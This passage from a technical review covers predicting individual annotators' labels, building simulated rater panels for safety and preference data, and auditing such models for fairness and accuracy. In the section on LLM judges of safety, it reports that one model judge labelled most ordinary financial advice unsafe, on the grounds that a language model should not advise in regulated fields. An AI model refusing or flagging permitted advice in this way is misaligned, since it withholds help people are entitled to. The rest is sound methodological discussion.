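- Neural collaborative filtering, a method from recommender systems
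- Kernel matrix factorization, another recommender method
- TabFM, a pretrained model that fills in missing values in tables

None of these is a prompted language model. In preliminary experiments, Lowmanstone and colleagues found that prompting cost too much and predicted no better than existing methods.

### Disagreement matters and label counts don't seem to

The analysis is a regression on the error of algorithm $m$ for annotator $a$ in dataset $d$:

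$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D D_{da} + \beta_S S_{da} + \gamma C_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

$Y$ is the mean squared error divided by the squared length of the rating scale. The term $\alpha_{md}$ accounts for how hard the dataset is for that algorithm, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $Y$ the regression does not explain. $D$ is the share of a text's other annotators who rated it differently from this annotator, averaged over the texts this annotator labelled in training. $S$ is the share of texts the annotator did not label, and $C$ is the logarithm of one plus their number of test labels. $D$, $S$ and $C$ are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

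One standard deviation more disagreement adds 0.025 to the error (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). For an algorithm that answers yes or no, that means 2.5 more wrong labels per hundred. Having fewer labels has no significant effect (coefficient 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003).

The disagreement effect is partly arithmetic, because an algorithm that predicts a text's average rating will do worse on people whose ratings are far from the average. But the effect remained when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms, including the averages. In a study by He and colleagues, PersonaJudge, which prompts language models, was also less accurate for annotators who diverged more from the others.

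The study is correlational, and its disagreement score reflects more than unusual opinions. Careless annotators disagree with everyone and are hard to predict, yet they may have no unusual opinions. The score also depends on which texts a person labeled. When five people split 3 to 2, each member of the majority differs from two of the four others, so someone who always sides with the majority on such texts still scores 50%. On a scale from 0 to 100, even ratings of 50 and 51 count as a disagreement.

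### Why models fall back on the typical answer

When a model has little information about a person, its best guess is close to what most people would say. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose the typical rating for crude jokes is $\mu$, and annotator $a$ has rated $n$ of them with an average of $\bar{y}_a$. A standard prediction for the next joke is

$$\hat{y}_a = \mu + \frac{n}{n+k}\,(\bar{y}_a - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

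where $\sigma^2$ is how much one person's ratings vary from joke to joke, and $\tau^2$ is how much people's long-run averages differ from each other. With no labels, the prediction is the typical rating. As $n$ grows, it moves towards the person's own average.

In this example, the scale runs from 0 to 4, the typical rating is 1.5, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\tau^2$ is 0.25, so $k$ is 4. Annotator G's long-run average is also 1.5, and annotator H's is 2.5.

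| Labels from the person | Average prediction for G | Average prediction for H | Squared error for G | Squared error for H | Squared error over all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Without their labels, the error for H is twice the error for G. Using G's own labels makes the predictions for G slightly worse, because chance variation in a few ratings pulls them away from a value that was already right. Shrinkage is still sensible if the goal is the lowest average error, but it makes predictions less accurate for people like H.

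Sixteen labels nearly close the gap, but only if all of them are about crude jokes. If H is strict about jokes and relaxed about insults, 16 labels spread evenly over four kinds of content give the model only four labels on jokes.

Language models' predictions also tend toward a generic answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The predictions varied less than the real answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the predictions differed on average by 0.175 from the model's answers without personal information and by 0.252 from the person's real answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The new studies often covered subjects far from the original questions,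 such as luxury shopping and hiring algorithms, so this tendency is probably weaker when the earlier answers come from the same labelling task.

### How more labels can help without showing up

The result on label counts is surprising because giving a model more of a person's labels improved its predictions in experiments by Sorensen and colleagues and in those with PersonaJudge. But these experiments varied the number of labels from the same people, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people.

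Even in the shrinkage example, the benefit of more labels is hard to see across a whole pool. Going from four labels to 16 cuts the average squared error by only 7%, because most of the error is variation from joke to joke that more labels can't remove.

Label counts also varied little in many of the datasets. After Lowmanstone and colleagues shrank the datasets, annotators in 20 of the 46 had fewer than five labels each on average, and in another eight every annotator had labelled every text. The regression weights annotators by their number of test labels, so someone with 1,000 labels counts about 50 times as much as someone with 20. Most of the weight therefore goes to annotators with many labels, who may be past the point where Sarumi and colleagues saw gains level off.

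The control for test labels may also hide some of the effect. The test set is close to a random 5% of all labels, so people with many test labels usually have many training labels. If extra training labels reduce error, $\gamma$ could absorb part of the reduction.

Other studies that compare annotators find that having more labels from a person has a weak or mixed effect on accuracy. In the Reddit moral verdicts, Plepi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between an annotator's number of training verdicts and accuracy. The correlation was strongest for family conflicts and absent for conflicts between friends. The effect also depends on the method. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that many of its separate models for each annotator did badly because those annotators had few labels, a problem that shared layers reduce.

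A model can predict a given annotator better when it has more of that annotator's labels, even though the number of labels people have given is a poor guide to which annotators it predicts well. The null result is therefore not a reason to collect only a few labels from everyone.

### Unusual opinions and demographic minorities

When Mokhberian and colleagues tested AART against per-annotator heads and a majority-label model, they also compared accuracy for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority, or who had given the fewest labels, with accuracy for everyone else.

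| Dataset and group compared with the rest | Majority-label model | Per-annotator heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement, least agreement | 14 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| English irony, least agreement | 14 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Toxic tweets, least agreement | 20 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| MD-Agreement, fewest labels | 3 points | 14 points | 6 points |
| English irony, fewest labels | 3 points | 3 points | 2 points |
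| Toxic tweets, fewest labels | 7 points | 7 points | 3 points |

Modelling individuals reduced the gap for dissenters on all three datasets, though only slightly on irony. The majority-label model has no information about individuals, yet its accuracy differed by three to seven points between annotators with few labels and the rest. These groups must therefore differ in something besides the number of labels, which is another reason to be careful when comparing annotators.

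Gaps between demographic groups tend to be smaller. In the Reddit data, the accuracy of each of the five models that Plepi and colleagues tested differed by no more than 1.8 points between men and women or between younger and older users. Accuracy varied much more between individuals. Some of that variation is chance, because the comparison included people with as few as ten test verdicts. If a model's true accuracy for a person is 67%, its measured accuracy on ten verdicts will typically be off by 15 points.

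Demographic gaps do appear in other data. Peng and colleagues got more accurate predictions for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Shrinkage toward the typical answer would produce the result for moderates if their answers lie closer to it. It may also explain why Atil and colleagues' persona prompts did poorly for Hispanic women.

The evidence suggests that unusual opinions are a more direct cause of bad predictions than demographics, and that demographic groups are affected when their members' opinions differ from the typical answer. Lowmanstone and colleagues can't test this because they deliberately left demographics out.

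Most of this evidence leaves out the smallest groups. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) excluded groups with fewer than 50 annotators from its analysis. These included Middle Eastern annotators (two people), Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators (four) and non-binary annotators (one). Researchers cannot tell from such data whether a model treats these groups fairly.

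### How to audit a model of annotators

Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field only describe gaps, and they suggest adopting formal criteria from other fairness research. One criterion, equal opportunity, would require a toxicity model to find the same share of comments that each group considers toxic. A developer should choose the criterion and the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results.

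The audit should start by comparing prediction error across annotators who dissent more or less often, after separating the effect of dissenting annotators from that of contested items. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, models got 30% to 45% of contested comments wrong when scored against the majority label. A randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the majority label on those comments a third of the time. Annotators who happened to receive many contested comments will therefore appear to be predicted badly by almost any model.

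A simple correction is to subtract each text's average disagreement from the annotator's own. On a text that splits five people 3 to 2, the average disagreement is 60%, so the three in the majority score −10 points and the two dissenters score +15. The auditor can then sort annotators into quarters by their corrected scores, calculated from training labels, and report each quarter's error next to that of a text-only baseline. If people in the top quarter give the same answers when they relabel texts two weeks later, carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

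An evaluation should next report the error for each group and the number of annotators in it. Averages should give each annotator equal weight, as the annotator-level F1 in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) does.

An audit should also report how well the model predicts the worst-served tenth of annotators, whoever they are. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, base this measure on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. On DICES, a model that gave one prediction per conversation had an F1 of 59.0 against majority labels, an average of 37.1 against individual annotators' labels, and 12.3 for the worst-served tenth. The worst tenth's score rose to 18.4 when the researchers chose conversations that the model was unsure about and gave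 each one to an annotator who had labelled very different conversations.

The worst-predicted tenth of annotators looks bad partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 75% for each of 100 annotators, and each has 20 test labels, the lowest-scoring ten will average about 58%. The auditor should identify the worst tenth using half of each annotator's test labels and score them on the other half. On Measuring Hate Speech, the worst tenth in the same study scored zero, which means little when most annotators have only one or two test labels.

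An audit may need more raters than a developer expects. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons between models, accounting for each rater's consistent behavior across items. On one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

### Consent and privacy

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy can withhold their ratings without getting much worse predictions, although they acknowledge that a correlational study can't confirm this. In the shrinkage example, this is true of G, whose predictions get no worse if G withholds ratings, but H would have to choose between privacy and being predicted correctly.

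Consent is especially doubtful for Reddit users, who never signed up as annotators. Plepi and colleagues warn that their methods could be used to profile people's views and put them under surveillance. They recommend telling users how a system uses their data and letting them opt out of automated decisions based on it. Developers should ask paid annotators for consent to modelling separately from consent to labelling, and the consent to modelling should cover any spoken reasons and interface logs the developers collect.

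Withdrawing consent is easier with some methods than with others. A developer can delete an annotator's demonstrations from a prompt or remove their learned vector, but a shared encoder trained on that person's labels still reflects those labels until someone retrains it without them.

Researchers need persistent annotator IDs to check results, but an ID attached to a rare combination of age, race and education may identify someone. Peng and colleagues published their participants' answers but withheld the recruitment platform's IDs, so other researchers can't contact the same people for new studies. That protects the participants, but it also prevents outside auditors from asking someone who disagreed with the other annotators whether they stand by a label.

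The audit produces sensitive data, since sorting annotators by dissent creates a list of people with unpopular opinions. If they are employees, their manager should see only the totals for each quarter, and the auditor should delete the individual scores once the audit ends.

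## Assembling a simulated panel to label safety and preference data

A developer whose model predicts individual raters reasonably well can combine the predictions into a simulated panel and use it to label items that no person has read. There are six steps:

1. Decide whom the panel represents. A company's reviewers, its users and the people its chatbot might harm are different populations, and the raters in a public dataset may not resemble any of them.
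2. Base each member of the panel on a real rater who has agreed to it, described by earlier labels where these exist. Members invented from combinations of attributes are likely to bring in stereotypes.
3. Predict a probability for each possible answer, for every member and item.
4. Draw each member's label at random from those probabilities.
5. Compare the panel with real people on items that both have labelled.
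6. Use the labels, but store them apart from human labels and keep the probabilities behind them.

Step 1 also determines the weights. If a group makes up 20% of the panel but 35% of users, each member's vote should count 1.75 times and everyone else's about 0.81 times. In jury learning, whoever runs the system picks the jury, which at least makes this choice explicit.

### Drawing labels instead of taking the likeliest answer

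The most common mistake is to skip step 4 and record each member's most likely answer. Suppose ten simulated raters each have a 60% probability of calling a reply safe. Recording their most likely answers gives a vote of 10 to 0 for "safe". If the developer instead draws each label at random with that probability, the vote is 6 to 4 on average, and "safe" gets between four and eight votes about nine times in ten.

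| How the developer gets the labels | Average votes for "safe" | Chance that two members agree | Individual labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 10 of 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Random draw | 6 of 10 | 52% | 52% |

The mistake is tempting because each member's most likely answer scores better on individual accuracy, as shown in the last column, which assumes that the probabilities are correct. Using the most likely answers is therefore right for a personalised filter. It is unsuitable for a panel, because it removes the minority from every item on which the members' probabilities all fall on the same side of 50%. A developer who needs only the split can average the probabilities, which avoids the noise of random draws.

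In preference data, false unanimity also distorts the reward model. Suppose each member has a 60% probability of preferring reply 1. A reward model that fits this split learns a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If it is instead trained on ten votes for reply 1 and none for reply 2, its loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the scores far apart. The chatbot then learns to strongly favour reply 1, even though 40% of people would prefer reply 2.

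Prompts can cause the same problem. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of combining simulated people's answers. The researcher can ask each persona for a percentage for every option and average the percentages, or ask each persona to pick one option and count the picks. Counting picks gives the 10 to 0 vote whenever the model reliably picks the most likely option. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a more severe collapse on questions that allow several answers, where no simulated respondent chooses some of the options. On a form like the one in DICES, a whole category of objection could go unselected.

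Random draws give the right split only if the 60% describes differences between people. It might instead reflect uncertainty about the reply, with a 60% chance that everyone finds it safe and a 40% chance that everyone finds it unsafe. Each member's 60% could still be perfectly calibrated, but real raters would always be unanimous while the simulated ones split 6 to 4. Checking individual predictions can't reveal this error, but it can be found by comparing the rate of agreement among simulated raters with the rate among real ones.

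Too little disagreement seems to be the more common problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested 22 candidate survey questions and found that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the simulated ranking matched the human one fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). When they were ranked by how much the answers varied, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey corrected the ranking by variation, but the simulated answers still varied too little.

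### Why nine models are not nine people

A tempting shortcut is to let several different language models vote. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

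$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is $9/4.52$, or about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2.3 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tests involve inferences from short texts, and an answer counts as an error if it differs from the majority answer of 100 people. RewardBench contains pairs of chatbot replies, each with a fixed correct choice.

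| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing models from different developers did not make the judges' errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with one judge from each developer had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including the Dawid-Skene method, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By comparison,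 Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

Newer models also make the same mistakes as each other. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, predict how people answered survey questions. They measured a model's accuracy by how many randomly chosen respondents it would take to get an equally accurate estimate. This number is $r = V/G$, where $V$ is the variance of one person's answer and $G$ is the model's mean squared error. On 961 older questions, the best model was worth 23 respondents and all sixteen combined were worth 25. On polls taken after the models' training, the figures were 49 and 50. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between them is poor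 evidence that they are right. Having one model play sixteen personas was not consistently more accurate than asking it directly for the percentages.

The same measure gives a much lower figure for labels. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the direct estimates of offensiveness had a squared error of 0.065. If one person's label has a variance of about 0.2, those estimates were about as accurate as the average of three raters' labels. Stronger models would probably do better, but the survey figures may not carry over to labelling.

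### What model judges disagree about

Effective votes measure how well a panel finds the majority answer, but a panel that represents people also has to disagree about the same things they do. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models disagreed with each other about safety less than people did, and the models' remaining disagreements often come from how developers built them.

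Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models judge GPT-4o mini's replies to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and to requests concerning overt harms such as violence and crime. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether the English replies were safe, alpha was 0.60 for overt harms but −0.04 for advice.

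The judges' labels for the advice still matched 74% of the time, because most of the judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. A panel of these six would therefore split over a loan question, but the developer could not learn from the split which people object, because it would reflect a difference in policy between models.

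Preference judges also tend to favour replies from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge replies written by the same four families. Replies received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, seemingly in part because judges favour text they find predictable. The mix of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Swapping the order of the two replies changed the judge's pick in 55.4% of cases, so much of the apparent disagreement in such a panel may come from the order of presentation.

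Without human labels, uniform ratings are easy to mistake for success. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of prompts, each paired with a demographic description. They present high reliability (0.87) and low demographic sensitivity (0.12) as good results. But a model that ignored the descriptions would have no demographic sensitivity and could be perfectly reliable. Many of the prompts came from DICES, whose human ratings could have shown how much sensitivity was appropriate.

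### Testing a population of value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether simulated raters disagree where real ones do. For each item, they sampled 100 value profiles that the encoder had written without seeing that item. The trained decoder then gave each profile $i$ a probability $p_i(k \mid x)$ for every answer $k$. If each simulated rater draws a label from these probabilities, the chance that two of them agree is

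$$\hat{A}(x) = \frac{1}{4950}\sum_{i<j}\sum_k p_i(k \mid x)\,p_j(k \mid x)$$

where 4,950 is the number of pairs among 100 profiles. Sorensen and colleagues compared this with how often real raters agreed on the same item.

Sorensen and colleagues found that simulated agreement rose with real agreement on all three datasets they tested. The relationship was statistically significant on the Kumar toxicity data and ValuePrism, but not on the small set of UK political statements. Simulated agreement explained less than 20% of the variance in real agreement, and they conclude that the simulation is not yet a precise tool.

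Part of the problem is that real agreement was measured from about five raters per item. Five people answering yes or no can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the share of pairs that agree is always 100%, 60% or 40%. If the true share of people who would call a comment toxic were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across comments, even a simulation that predicted every share exactly would explain only about 36% of the variance in agreement among five raters. A result just under 20% would then be more than half of what was achievable, although the actual maximum depends on how varied the comments are.

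DICES would allow a much more precise test, since at least 60 people rated each conversation. Sorensen and colleagues left it out because the profiles were already based on the same conversations. Someone could repeat the test on DICES by setting some conversations aside before writing the profiles. Identifying the annotators helped a fine-tuned model match the spread of labels on contested DICES items, which gives some reason to expect a good result.

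### Filling gaps in a dataset

A less ambitious use of predicted labels is to fill the empty cells in a grid of items and annotators, which Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) call imputation. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, they tried this on six datasets, using two recommender methods and a model with a separate head for each annotator.

After imputation with neural collaborative filtering, the labels for each item varied less on every dataset. The share of labels that differed from the majority fell on most datasets but rose on the politeness dataset and a set of social media posts.

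The researchers then trained a new model on the completed grids and tested it on real individual labels. The scores are weighted F1, which counts common answers more heavily.

| Dataset and items | Trained on original labels | Trained on the completed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, low disagreement | 0.481 | 0.352 |
| Politeness, high disagreement | 0.193 | 0.121 |
| Gab hate speech, low disagreement | 0.965 | 0.968 |
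| Gab hate speech, high disagreement | 0.717 | 0.654 |
| Social Chemistry, low disagreement | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| Social Chemistry, high disagreement | 0.404 | 0.394 |

On the Gab posts, imputing the missing labels clearly hurt results where annotators disagreed, but not where they agreed. Each post had labels from three or four of the 18 annotators, so about 80% of the labels in the completed grid were predictions, and the new model trained on it mostly learned to reproduce the imputation model's output.

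Imputed labels helped as extra demonstrations. On five of the six datasets, ChatGPT predicted a held-out label better from 30 imputed examples than from the person's few real ones. This test used the 30 annotators with the fewest labels in each dataset. The F1 on sentiment rose from 0.31 to 0.60. The size of the gain is uncertain because each score is computed from only 30 labels and Lowmanstone and colleagues reported the best of several prompts.

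Xu and colleagues, who built the DEM-MoE mixture of experts, generated synthetic labels by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 play personas with the demographic profiles of real annotators. Compared with always predicting the dataset's mean rating, the model had a lower average error on offensiveness, toxicity and DICES safety, but a higher one on politeness and doctor–patient conversations.

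Xu and colleagues then added the synthetic labels to DEM-MoE's training data in varying amounts and with varying weights. The labels helped most with offensiveness and safety, helped little with politeness and did not help with the doctor–patient ratings. Randomly chosen personas generally helped more than personas picked to add variety. DICES-350 has no missing ratings, so the improvement there may have come from Llama's general knowledge of harmful text. Xu and colleagues recommend never replacing real judgments with synthetic labels.

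### How dissent can shrink from one round to the next

Once a panel's labels enter a dataset, they may train the model behind the next panel. Researchers have measured parts of a single round of this process. Imputation reduced the variation in labels, and the model trained on the imputed data predicted individuals worse. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels did systematically worse on rare classes, as the language model itself had. They were also less consistent across training runs. On one political dataset, agreement between runs fell from an alpha of 0.84 with human labels to 0.44 with labels from a seven-billion-parameter model. A model that neglects unusual answers will probably do badly on both rare classes and dissenting raters, though the two are not the same.

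None of these experiments continued for a second round, so the following is inference. If the developer records only the most likely answers, a 40% minority can disappear in the first round, leaving later models no data from which to recover it. Shrinkage removes differences more slowly. With 16 labels, it turned annotator H's average of 2.5 into a prediction of 2.3. If a second model learned from 16 of those predicted labels and shrank them by the same proportion towards the typical rating of 1.5, it would predict 2.14, and a third would predict 2.01. After three rounds, the gap between H and the typical rating would have shrunk by about half.

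Drawing labels at random prevents the first kind of loss but not the second. Small panels also lose rare views by chance. If 10% of people object to a reply, a panel of five will have no objectors 59% of the time, and the drawn labels alone will show a unanimous vote. Storing the probabilities too preserves the minority view.

The most important precaution is to keep the original human labels in the training data at every round. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 research in which training on both real and synthetic data prevented model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' output. A developer should also never add predicted labels to a rater's record, even if they were useful as extra demonstrations in one prompt.

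### An acceptance test

The closest thing to a ready-made test comes from Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. If $R_h$ is Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and $R_m$ is alpha after the swap, the model passes when

$$R_m - R_h + \varepsilon > 0, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

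in at least 95% of the resampled datasets. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, and the test scales it down for larger panels. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the pairs of model and dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 47% with the best prompt for each pair. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human alpha is below 0.2. DICES-350, at 0.24 according to Xu and colleagues, is barely above that.

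The test suits a developer who wants one good label per item. It is too easy for a simulated panel, because a model that always gives the majority answer raises agreement and passes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while failing a smaller group, and they suggest running the test separately within each group. A panel also needs an upper limit on agreement. An older test they mention provides one by rejecting models that raise agreement, though they treat this as a drawback.

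Another useful check is to count ghost predictions, cases where the model gives an item a label that no human gave it (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026, *The Ghost Annotator*). Larger models were more confident than smaller ones in their ghost predictions, so high confidence is not a safe reason to skip human review. The count means little with five raters, because a group that small will often include no one who holds a view shared by 10% of people. A group of 32 would miss that view only 3% of the time.

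A reasonable acceptance test for a simulated panel would use at least 100 new items, half of them contested. At least 20 real raters from the population the panel represents would label each item.

| What to check | How | When the panel passes |
|---|---|---|
| The split on each item | Compare the panel's shares with the real ones | It is closer than a single direct estimate from the same model |
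| Agreement between members | Compare simulated and real agreement, item by item | Agreement is neither too high nor too low, by a margin set in advance |
| Knowledge of individuals | Shuffle the members' descriptions and predict again | Predictions of deviation items get worse |
| Groups | Repeat the first two checks within each group | Every group passes |
| Ghost predictions | Count drawn labels that no real rater gave | They are no more common than among a second set of real raters |

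Twenty raters are still a noisy reference. On an item that splits people 60 to 40, the share of the twenty who choose a label will typically differ from the share in the wider population by 11 percentage points. The developer should subtract this noise from the panel's error, or split the real raters in half and compare the halves to see how closely people match each other.

### The human labels to keep

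Passing once is not a reason to stop asking people. A small human sample can correct the panel's averages, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* demonstrates. For a group $g$ with $N_g$ predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$, the basic form of the correction is

$$\hat{\theta}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_i \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\pi_i}$$

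where $S$ is the set of items for which the developer also collects a human label $y_i$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of collecting it. If the panel says that a group finds 20% of replies unsafe, and on a random sample the group's real members say "unsafe" 12 points more often than the panel, the corrected figure is 32%.

On offensiveness ratings, confidence intervals from GPT-5.2 with persona prompts contained an age group's true average only 13.3% of the time, and never for people aged 35 to 49. Adding human labels raised the overall rate to 95%. Collecting more of the human labels from badly predicted groups cut the error for people aged 50 and over from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Equal random sampling is therefore a better default unless the main concern is the group with the largest error.

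With 400 human labels per group, a corrected yes-or-no share would usually be within about five percentage points of the true share. The correction applies only to averages and doesn't change the labels on individual items.

Human answers can also improve the predictions. Bang and colleagues found that adding twelve other models to the strongest one was worth 1.5 more respondents, while adding real results from three other questions in the same survey to its prompt was worth seven. For subgroups, the strongest model was worth 27 respondents alone and 163 with the overall result in its prompt. If labelling works similarly, a few human labels would be a better use of money than a second model judge.

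In some cases, real annotators should do the labelling:

- One wrong label would matter a great deal. In the survey experiment, the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's squared error.
- The human data contains few people from a group that the decision affects. Nobody can test how well the panel represents them.
- The judgment depends on personal experience, as with the doctor–patient conversations.
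- The chatbot, the safety policy or the kind of content has changed since the raters gave their labels.
- Someone intends to claim that a group of people finds a reply acceptable. Only members of the group can say so.
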